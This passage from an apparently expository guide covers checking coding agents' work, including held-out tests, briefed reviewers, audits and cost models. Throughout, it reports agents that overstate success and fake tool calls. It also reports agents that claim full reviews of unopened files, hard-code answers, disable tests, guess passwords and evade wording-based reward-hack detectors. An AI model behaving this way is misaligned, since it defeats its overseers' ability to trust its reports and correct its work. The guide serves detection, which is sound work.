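Running the code is worthwhile because reading alone can reveal almost nothing about whether it works. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build or improve other agents in 25 tasks. For the ten tasks that started from an empty folder, a model also read the finished source code and scored it out of 100 without running it. Excluding the weakest coding agent's work, deliveries that later earned nothing on hidden cases averaged 44.2 on this reading score, and the rest averaged 45.8.

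### Checking the report against the work record

The agent's report needs its own review. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports. More than a third contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning one that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support, and 100 contained two or more.

A search for claims with no matching command would miss many of these, because in their examples the agent had often run a real command, but the result established less than the report claimed. They sorted 339 such claims from other reports into the four types in the table. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to several types.

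| Type of claim | Share | Example | What the reviewer should ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | "All changes are in place", although other forms on the same page still had the old text fields | Which requirements did the agent actually check, and under what conditions? |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | "All clean", based on a line showing only that a code checker had run and fixed nothing | What does the full output show? |
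| Faulty explanation | 12.4% | A definite cause for missing sound that no check had isolated | What rules out other causes? |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | "Deployed and healthy", based on a health check of the previous version | Which version did the check run on? |

Yang and colleagues then used these types to brief a model, GPT-6 Astra. They gave it each report and the record of the work that preceded it. The model identified the claims it could check, compared them with the record, and gave a verdict with evidence for each. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and a plain question: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?"

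| | Briefed | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 2.2% | 4.2% |
| Share of alarms that were right | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the catch rate and the share of alarms that were correct. Macro-F1 averages that score for unfaithful claims with the equivalent score for faithful ones. The briefed model scored about 13 points higher (the 95% interval is 9.7 to 15.5, well above zero), catching more unfaithful claims and raising fewer false alarms.

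In one report, the agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down. The code had a "Load more" button instead. The briefed model caught the difference, while the model given the plain question found nothing clearly wrong.

The two differed in more than the list of types, though. The plain question came with no fixed set of claims to check and no required answer format. Going through a report claim by claim may account for much of the improvement, since a model that answers in free form can stop after the first few problems. The researchers acknowledge that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the types. It also involved only models, so it can't show how much a list would help a human reviewer. A company can use both the list and the claim-by-claim format, so it hardly matters to the company which one helped more.

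Briefing can also make a reviewer too strict. In one case, an agent reported that installing a package had created a file, which is what that command normally does. The briefed model flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

### Reviewing several milestones side by side

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, tested reviewing models without showing them the list of 54 kinds of reward hacking in the benchmark. The benchmark, TRACE, has 517 records of coding sessions, of which 249 are benign and the rest contain reward hacking. A model wrote the sessions, and three software engineers checked them.

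The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each session by itself and 63% when it saw several sessions together. These are macro-F1 scores, not catch rates. A higher proportion of benign sessions in the group also helped. The tests date from January 2026 and are a poor guide to how current models would do, but other reviewers could plausibly benefit from comparison too, since a suspicious shortcut stands out more next to ordinary work. An examiner could try giving the reviewer two or three accepted milestones along with the new one, provided someone has closely examined the accepted ones.

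The models did better on hacks visible in the code's form than on those a reviewer can recognize only by understanding the code's purpose. People did well on both. Short contest programs like those in EvilGenie seem easier for models to judge.

### Whether the reviewer did the review

An agent reviewer can also defer or fake its work. In the experiment by Smyth and colleagues, agents left files unopened in about two thirds of their reviews. They explicitly claimed a complete review in 52.8% of these cases and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, although the instructions asked them to report how they had scoped the review.

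The researchers had planted defects in the files, such as a problem that the agent could recognize only by connecting lines from several files.

| Type of review | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened but claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Left files unopened and said so | 76.8% |

Reviews falsely described as complete missed defects about 1.8 times as often as reviews in which the reviewer opened every file. Openly partial reviews missed defects most often, partly because many of them covered a set of mathematical proofs whose defects were especially hard to find. But their readers knew that the rest still needed review.

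When Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to subagents, the agents were more likely to open every file. But they still failed to disclose the gap in 83–100% of the incomplete reviews, depending on the model.

In the experiment, Smyth and colleagues used the output of the agent's tools to work out what it had read, rather than relying on the agent's own account. Anyone who runs a reviewing agent can do the same. The software around the reviewer logs every line that reaches the model, including lines that subagents read, and compares them with the submitted files. If the log shows that the reviewer never opened the file with the refund code, the examiner can send the review back without reading it.

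The log should count lines as well as files. Of the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the text. Even a complete log can't show that the reviewer understood anything. When the agent had received every line needed to identify a planted defect, it reported the defect 83.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when some of those lines were missing.

Planted defects measure whether the reviewer notices what it reads. Before the review, the examiner hides a few known faults in a copy of the milestone, such as a swallowed error in the import code and a discount that applies only to even order numbers. If the copy has 40 files, three of which contain one planted fault each, and the reviewer opens a random half, the chance that it opens all three faulty files is 20/40 × 19/39 × 18/38, or about 12%.

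A missed fault is weaker evidence, because even a thorough reviewer that notices each fault independently with a probability of 83% finds all three only 58% of the time. The results are therefore more useful for comparing reviewers over many milestones than for rejecting a single review. Some of the faults should be kinds the briefing doesn't list, since a reviewer could otherwise score well by searching only for the listed signs. The examiner also has to keep the doctored copy well away from the real program.

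### Reviewers that share the builder's mistakes

A model that reviews code written by the same model or a closely related one may overlook errors it would have made itself. Such pairings are common. Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to review solutions, some of which GPT-5.5 had written, and Wang and colleagues list among their benchmark's limitations that the judge and builder come from the same model family. Neither study measured how much the pairing affected the results.

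One of Yao and colleagues' cases shows that models from different companies can also interpret a task the same way. The task was to add a flag to a text display that shows whether the view is following the newest entries. The description didn't say what the flag should be when automatic scrolling is off. The reference solution set it to false, but all 30 solutions under review set it to true. Yao and colleagues blame the description, and both readings make sense. But if the customer had wanted false, a second model reviewing the work would probably have missed the error.

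Switching providers didn't help in Sion and April's comparison of independently written tests, though that covered only one pair of models. A company can compare candidates on defects it has planted, including a few misread requirements, such as a discount subtracted after tax.

The requirements are the best place for a person to look. Someone who knows the business can read the list of requirements, and the reviewer's interpretation of each, much faster than the code. A demonstrating test also helps because it turns that interpretation into a concrete number they can check.

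### Agents that learn to leave out the signs

The comment about forcing the data to be smaller made that case easy to spot, but the agent could have cut the data without leaving a comment. Signs of deferred work in the text of the code are easy to remove. An agent could move the lookup table from the code to a data file called `pricing_cache`, and replace `NotImplementedError` with a polite message that the service is busy. The program still wouldn't compute a total or refund any money.

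Training can unintentionally teach a model to do this. *HackTrace* (2026) describes a coding model that was penalized during training when detectors flagged reward hacking. The model learned to evade a detector based on the wording of its output. A detector that used the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while generating text, kept working on the model's later output. Most companies that rent a model can't access its activations, so they have to rely on what the program does.

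Yang and colleagues warn that their own detector carries the same risk. They cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to predict the results of an agent's actions learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. The assurances raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate.

Agents can fake the work record too, which is another reason not to let them keep their own logs. According to Smyth and colleagues, METR, which evaluates AI models, examined about 1,300 transcripts from an incident in which agents expected a scorer to read their records. At least 96 of the transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

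The quick checks that run the program are the hardest to evade. An agent that knows the reviewer will try a valid refund has little choice but to make refunds work. When the reviewer finds a hard-coded total, the examiner should send back a counterexample, as it would after a failed held-out test. Telling the agent to "remove the hard-coded values" encourages it to hide them better.

### Making it easy to admit unfinished work

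All these checks are easier if the agent says what is missing. In two of their three groups of tasks, Wang and colleagues compared the agents' final reports with the record of what the agents had done. The record contradicted 9 of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial work or failure.

In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. In another, Qwen3.6 called its research agent complete and validated and said all citations were in order, one round after a judge had found no matching citations. The 21 frank reports are too few to show that such reports are always accurate, and a report that admits failure makes fewer claims that could be contradicted. It still makes sense to spend more of the review on claims of completion.

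A company can make frank reports more common by requiring a list of unfinished items with every milestone. For refunds, the list might be:

- **Finished:** refunds reduce the stored balance (checked with a refund of 13.20 on order 3001).
- **Unfinished:** the program does not yet contact the payment provider.
- **Not tested:** two refunds of the same invoice at the same moment.
- **Help needed:** a password for the provider's test account.

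The agent has to write "none" if nothing is unfinished, so it can no longer leave a gap unmentioned, as agents did in 27.5% of the incomplete reviews in Smyth and colleagues' experiment. It can still write "none" falsely, but that is a definite claim the reviewer can check.

The last item matters because an agent may be unable to finish without help. In Matter's experiment, agents that couldn't get a required software package often invented a substitute. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a way to ask for help changes what agents do when stuck. The researchers took 102 repair tasks from Python projects and added obstacles, such as source files the agent had no permission to change. Eight models attempted the tasks with and without a tool called `escalate_to_human`, which ends the run and sends a structured request for help.

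The following results are for obstacles that only outside help could remove. The agents typically had enough evidence of the problem after seven or eight steps.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Further tool calls after that point, on average | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that continued to the 80-step limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe workaround after that point | 3.89% | 0.68% |

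The unsafe workarounds included guessing passwords and disabling the tests that the agent was supposed to pass. Every workaround the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it was stuck. Even without the tool, the agents could have submitted the work as unverified, so permission to admit failure was not enough by itself. The tool came with instructions on when to use it, so the experiment can't separate the tool's effect from that of the instructions.

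Agents can also ask for help when they don't need it. In ten runs with a temporary fault, the agent gave up without repairing anything, although the fault would have cleared after another attempt. Nine of the ten runs were by GPT-5.6 Terra. An examiner can require agents to retry at least once before asking for help.

Some models rarely used the tool to request help. Qwen3-Coder-30B did so in only 19.7% of the runs where it needed help. On a separate set of tasks, Chen and colleagues added a simple program that detected telltale combinations of errors and prompted this model to consider what work was still possible. Its help requests rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of blocked runs, while its success on ordinary tasks hardly changed.

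The requests almost always described the obstacle and the help needed, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress. Whoever took over would have had to work out which changes the agent had saved and tested. The list of finished, unfinished and untested items is meant to supply this information.

The agent also needs a reason to fill in the list honestly. If the examiner rejects every milestone with an unfinished item and accepts every one marked "none", the agent benefits from hiding unfinished work. The examiner should require nothing more than finishing the work when the agent discloses a gap, and should audit deeply when the agent has concealed one. In the refund example, the company could accept the stored balances now, supply the password and make the connection to the payment provider a separate milestone.

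## What each technique costs and how much it catches

A company that used all six techniques on every milestone could spend more on checking than on the software. To compare them, it helps to count everything in hours of a skilled person's time, usually the scarcest resource. The expected cost of a check then has four parts:

expected cost = setup + (milestones × running cost) + (flags × follow-up cost) + (missed fakes × harm)

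Setup covers writing the tests, rules or briefing. Follow-up is the time it takes to check whether a flag is right. The harm of a missed fake is how much worse it is to discover it late than at the checkpoint.

Suppose a check has a catch rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Setup takes 10 hours, each run takes six minutes of someone's time, each flag takes an hour to follow up, and each missed fake wastes 20 hours. The table shows the result for 100 milestones.

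| | 10 fakes in 100 | 1 fake in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 8 | 0.8 |
| False flags | 4.5 | 4.95 |
| Setup and running | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Follow-up | 12.5 hours | 5.75 hours |
| Harm from missed fakes | 40 hours | 4 hours |
| Total with the check | 72.5 hours | 29.75 hours |
| Total without it | 200 hours | 20 hours |

With these numbers, the check saves more than it costs if more than about 1.6% of milestones are fake. At 10%, most flags are correct and the check saves far more than it costs. At 1%, about six flags in seven are false and the company would do better without the check.

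Follow-up can take much less than an hour. In the trial at Meta by Becker and colleagues, it took engineers only minutes, after automatic filters had cut the human review load by about 70%.

### When reading stops paying

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how good a model must be before a person should stop reading its drafts. In his model, a fault takes κ minutes to find on average, and the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e<sup>−V/κ</sup>. A fault costs r minutes to repair if the reader finds it and c minutes if it gets through. If a share q of drafts contain a fault, the first minute of reading finds one with a probability of about q/κ and saves c − r minutes when it does. Reading is therefore worth starting only if

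q > κ ÷ (c − r)

With κ = 5, r = 10 and c = 600, the threshold is 0.85%. For milestones, if a reader needs an hour on average to find a fake and finding it saves 20 hours, the threshold is 5%. Reading every milestone pays when 10% are fake. But once the check in the table has removed eight of the ten fakes, only about 2.3% of the accepted milestones are fake, and reading all of those no longer pays. (The formula assumes at most one important fault per draft, so it is only a rough guide.)

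A company can't observe q directly. To show with 95% confidence that q is below 5%, an auditor would need 59 clean audits in a row, even if audits never missed anything. To show that q is below Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, the auditor would need 352.

Trusting an agent too much also does more harm than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, a reader who underestimates a high error rate by a factor of ten saves about 12 minutes of reading and repair per draft but loses 33.5 minutes overall. A reader who overestimates it by the same factor loses about 7 minutes. Lijo also had an AI reviewer check briefs with nine figures each. When told that the drafter made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures than when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment used one model with explicit costs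 in its instructions, so the result may not carry over to people.

### Cost per additional catch

The cost per additional catch is the extra cost of a check divided by the number of fakes it catches that every cheaper check missed. Suppose the check in the first table is a held-out test suite, and the company is considering adding a second suite or a round of demonstrations. The figures are invented, and the costs include follow-up.

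| Check | Cost | Fakes caught, out of 10 | Not already caught | Cost per additional catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 32.5 hours | 8 | 8 | 4.1 hours |
| Second test suite | 30 hours | 7 | 1 | 30 hours |
| Demonstrations | 36 hours | 4 | 2 | 18 hours |

If a missed fake adds 20 hours of work, the demonstrations are worth adding and the second suite isn't. The second suite takes fewer hours per catch (4.3, against 9 for the demonstrations), but the held-out tests also found six of its seven fakes, so it takes about 30 hours to catch one new fake.

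Lijo's "break-even defect cost" applies the same idea to a tool that saves time but lets more errors through. He reports it because nobody outside the company can say what an error costs there. The company only has to judge whether a missed fake would cost more than the figure in the last column.

### How long experts take

There is little direct evidence on how long people need to review agents' work, but there is more on how often they reject it. Most of this evidence concerns pull requests, which are proposed code changes that someone must approve before they become part of a project.

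METR (2026) had four active maintainers of three Python projects review 296 AI-written pull requests, most of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know which changes came from an AI. They would have rejected roughly half of the pull requests that passed, even after METR adjusted for how strict and inconsistent maintainers are. The reasons included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the reported problem.

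The adjustment was necessary because the maintainers accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. If those changes were all sound, a reviewer with this standard would send back about a third of sound milestones. But maintainers judge much more than whether work is fake, and this group lacked their usual automatic tools. The AI models were from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback. METR asked the maintainers to record how long each review took, but its write-up gives no figure.

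METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, does estimate repair time. Staff examined 15 pull requests by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found none ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to fix each one, or 26 minutes each for the four that had passed all the original developers' tests. The developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to do the tasks. Of the four that passed, only one had a fault in its core function, but all lacked adequate tests.

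*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional office tasks, assumes that an expert reviews every output. Lijo calculates that this review alone limits GPT-5's speedup to 3.6 times, so reviewing takes over a quarter of the time the expert would need to do the task, or about two hours for the average seven-hour task. The tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming projects, would take an expert 40 to 400 hours. If the same proportion held for code, which nobody has shown, reviewing one of these projects would take 11 to 111 hours.

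Records from software projects don't settle the matter because they show how long a pull request stayed open, not how long anyone spent reading it. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests are merged faster on average than people's, but that pull requests from four of the five agents attract more comments. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found less review time and fewer comments. It also found that the only person who examined an agent's change was often the one who had asked for it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, of the agent-written pull requests with any recorded review, 57.6% were reviewed only by agents and 8.1% only by people. A pull request may therefore be merged quickly because the change was easy or because the reviewer was careless.

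Some developers in METR's productivity experiments struggled to report how many hours they spent on a task because they worked on something else while the agent ran (METR, 2026).

What the agent hands in also affects how much work reviewers have to do. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners, who said their willingness to review AI-written changes depended on a limited scope, a stated reason, evidence beyond the automatic tests, and a person who would answer for the code. They call the work that falls on reviewers when these are missing "reviewability debt". They also cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) asked reviewers to rank eight activities by the time they take. For AI-written changes,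 writing feedback moved down the ranking, and coordinating with others, including the person who had prompted the agent, moved up slightly. The rankings don't show how many hours each activity takes. A checkpoint can save its reviewers some of this work by requiring the reasons and evidence with every milestone.

### What machines cost

Published machine costs are low but cover only some of the techniques.

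- For mutation testing, Otterson, who paid at most a few cents per killed mutant, quotes $0.27 per run for a similar system called AdverTest. Running the mutants takes computer time as well. A suite that takes two minutes needs almost 17 hours for 500 mutants, unless several machines share the work.
- For property-based testing, Maaz and colleagues' agent cost about $10 per valid bug.
- For model reviewers, the nearest figure comes from *CAPRA* (2026), a system that comments on software-architecture reports for a university course. It took about four minutes and $0.44 per report, while an instructor needs 30 to 45 minutes. The reports are documents of 10 to 70 pages, so a milestone with thousands of lines of code could cost much more.
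- For demonstrations, a proxy is *AgentHorizon* (2026), for which reviewers checked 850 recorded computer tasks in 212.5 hours, or 15 minutes each. Half of the recordings in the dataset have 121 steps or more. An examiner who also chooses inputs and does a clean build will need longer.

There seem to be no published figures on how long it takes to write a held-out test suite for one milestone or to audit an agent's work in depth, so a company has to time its own first few.

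### The six techniques compared

| Technique | Who does the work | Setup and running cost | Catches best | Misses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | A person or separate model writes them; a script runs them | High setup for each milestone, then almost free | Stored answers; features that work only separately | Whatever the tests don't exercise | Good for failures in general; few confirmed fakes |
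| Mutation testing | A tool makes the mutants; a model or person writes the missing tests | Low setup; computer time and a few cents per mutant killed | Tests that check almost nothing | Features that don't exist | Good for the strength of tests; no catch rate for fakes |
| Property-based testing | A person or model writes the rules; software generates inputs | Moderate setup, then cheap | Lookup tables; code for common cases only | Weak rules; effects outside the program | Good for bugs; little on fakes |
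| Demonstrations | A person or model uses the program | Low setup; from 15 minutes to a few hours each | Stubs; demo code that bypasses the real component | Rare inputs; security; maintainability | Documented cases and small experiments |
| Random deep audits | An expert who had no part in the work | Low setup; hours for each audit | Habitual faking, including unexpected kinds | Most single fakes, because the draw skips them | Field experiments on people; none on coding agents |
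| Briefed reviewers | Usually a model, with a person for its flags | Low setup; minutes of model time, plus follow-up | False reports; signs visible in the code | Faults that show only when the code runs; disguised signs | One good comparison for false reports; weaker for code |

The table has no column for catch rates because rates from different studies are not comparable. Gabor and colleagues counted solutions that didn't solve the problem, Otterson counted surviving mutants, and Yang and colleagues counted unfaithful claims. None of these is the same as a faked milestone. Even two studies of the same technique can report different rates because one used easier fakes. A fair comparison would run all six techniques on the same milestones, with the same fakes, and record which fakes each technique caught, but no such experiment seems to exist.

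### Why overlap matters

If two checks each catch 80% of fakes and their misses are independent, together they catch 96%. The combined rate can be as low as 80%, if both miss the same fakes, or as high as 100%, if no fake gets past both.

Real checks tend to miss the same things. Shukla and colleagues also tried their two ways of finding properties on Python libraries with 365 planted bugs. One caught 88% and the other 85%. If their misses had been independent, about 7 bugs would have escaped both, but 23 did. Both methods had used the same documentation and code. The overlap was much smaller on the applications built by agents, where one method worked from requirements and the other from code. This suggests choosing checks that use different evidence, such as a test of the program's behavior and a comparison of the report with the work record.

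Adding a check also adds false alarms. If two checks each wrongly flag 5% of sound milestones and either flag is enough for a rejection, up to 10% of sound milestones are sent back. *SWE-Marathon* uses this strict rule for some tasks. After the automatic tests run, an agent operates the finished program, and the lower of the two scores counts. Rejecting only when both checks agree would reduce false alarms but let through every fake that only one check catches. A compromise is to reject immediately when a test with a clear basis in the requirements fails, and to investigate further when the evidence is weaker.

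### Why cheap checks go first

If a checkpoint ends at the first rejection, the order of its checks affects how long it takes. When rejections are independent, the fastest order on average ranks checks by their time divided by their chance of rejecting the milestone, lowest first. Suppose the automatic tests take six minutes and reject 12.5% of milestones, while an expert's reading takes four hours and rejects 20%. Running the tests first takes 3.6 hours per milestone on average, and reading first takes 4.1. The real saving is larger, because a milestone that fails the tests comes back with different code, and an expert who had already read it would have to read it again.

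Early information can also help schedule reviewers. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' changes tend either to be merged at once or to fail repeatedly, and that larger changes attract more review. It is therefore reasonable to reserve an expert's time based on a change's size, but small changes still need to be checked, because a stub is one of the smallest changes an agent can submit.

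### Why some audits should go to milestones that passed

In the first example, the check accepts 87.5 milestones on average, two of them fake. Auditing ten of these at random, at four hours each and with an 80% chance of recognizing a fake, catches 0.18 fakes on average. Judged by catches alone, the audits aren't worth the time, because each additional catch takes about 220 hours and a missed fake loses only 20.

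These audits are useful because they test the other checks. Auditing a flagged milestone can reveal a false alarm, but not the fakes that the checks missed. If two of the ten audits found fakes, the company would have good reason to doubt its 80% catch rate, because that would happen only about 1.4% of the time if the rate were correct.

The overlap between two checks gives an estimate of how many fakes both missed, but the estimate is too low when the same fakes are hard for both checks, as they often are. If the checks find a and b fakes, with m in common, the estimated total is ab ÷ m. Ecologists count fish this way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. For Shukla and colleagues' planted bugs, the formula gives 321 × 309 ÷ 288, or about 344. The two methods together had found 342, so the estimate implies that only two or three bugs were left, when there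 were 23. Random audits don't require the two checks' misses to be independent, as this formula does, though they can miss hard fakes too.

### Two budgets for the invoicing program

The hours in this table are illustrative and cover all five milestones.

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 2 hours: totals and refunds | 8 hours: all milestones |
| Properties | 1 hour: the full-refund rule | 4 hours: also sequences of orders, refunds and exports |
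| Briefed model reviewer | 1 hour: one briefing for all milestones | 3 hours: also planted faults to test the reviewer |
| Demonstrations | 1 hour: the whole workflow at the end | 5 hours: one per milestone, with components disabled |
| Mutation testing | none | 4 hours: on the held-out tests for totals and refunds |
| Deep audits | none | 12 hours: totals, refunds and one other milestone drawn at random |
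| Following up flags | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Total | 6 hours | 40 hours |

Most of the small budget goes to the code that calculates or moves money. The held-out tests expose both fakes, and the lookup table fails at the second milestone, before the agent builds the database and the export on top of it. Mutation testing would have caught neither, and random audits make little sense for only five milestones.

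The other 34 hours of the large budget catch nothing more in this example, because both fakes are already known. They protect against a fake that the cheaper checks would miss, such as a refund that lowers the stored balance but never reaches the payment provider. Suppose there is a 10% chance of one such fake, and the larger set of checks would catch it 80% of the time. Each additional catch then takes an average of 34 ÷ 0.08, or 425 hours. That is too much if a bookkeeper looks at every invoice anyway, but it could be worthwhile if the program pays refunds to thousands of customers without anyone looking, because a single fault could cost more than 425 hours of checking.

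The random choice in the large budget should be made even if the other three milestones have passed every check, because nothing else in the plan would reveal a weakness shared by the tests, the demonstrations and the reviewer.

### How long a catch rate lasts

A catch rate is measured on the fakes that a particular agent produced at a particular time. *The Verification Horizon*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, argues that no fixed way of scoring a coding agent stays effective as the agent improves. The team wants a check to be practical at scale, reflect what the user actually wants, and hold up against an agent that is learning to pass it. Most checks meet two of these criteria. Tests are practical at scale and fairly hard to fool, but they cover little of what the user wants. Model judges are also practical at scale and cover more, but a stronger agent can learn to exploit them. Expert review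 is broad and hard to fool, but there aren't enough experts.

The evidence comes from training, where the team rewarded a coding model for passing tests and watched for shortcuts, such as looking up the original developers' fix online. Late in training, the model still passed many tests, but the share of tasks it solved without a shortcut fell sharply. In another run, a monitor read the record of each attempt and penalized shortcuts. After every stretch of training, a reviewing agent looked through recent attempts for new shortcuts, and the team added recurring ones to the monitor's list.

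| Average over three benchmarks | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests using a known shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The monitor also produced these figures, so any trick it missed counted as an honest success. The 0.6% is therefore a minimum, and some of the 60.5% may be undetected shortcuts.

The team saw a different kind of gaming in website tasks. When a judge scored the code and screenshots, the model learned to raise its score by writing longer and longer code. This didn't happen with a judge that clicked through the running page, which is another reason to expect checks that run the program to resist gaming for longer than checks that read it.

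A company that rents a model puts much less pressure on its checks than a developer does in training, because the model doesn't learn from each rejection. But the developer may train the next version against similar tests and judges. The paper therefore supports remeasuring the catch rate whenever the model changes, but it doesn't show how fast the rate will fall. Nobody seems to have tracked the same check's catch rate over several generations of agents.

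Warning a reviewer about every new trick helps only up to a point. The Qwen team revised the instructions for a model that evaluates whole programs, each time to fix a fault in its evaluations. The model had judged code without running it, skipped tests of the complete program, and repaired code before scoring it. Over four versions, the share of cases in which it picked the best of up to four programs rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth version, with long lists of prohibitions, lowered the share to 59.6%. A stronger model might cope with a longer list, but the company should test each new briefing on the same planted fakes as the old one.

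Planted fakes matter more as agents improve, because the number of flags becomes a poor guide to how well the check works. Suppose a better agent fakes 2 milestones in 100 instead of 10, but its fakes are harder to spot, so the catch rate falls from 80% to 40%. The check now raises about six flags instead of twelve or thirteen, and five of the six are false. The agent has become more honest and the check has become worse, but the company can't tell either from the flags alone. If the new model writes 20 fakes as a test and the check finds only eight, the company knows that the check needs work.
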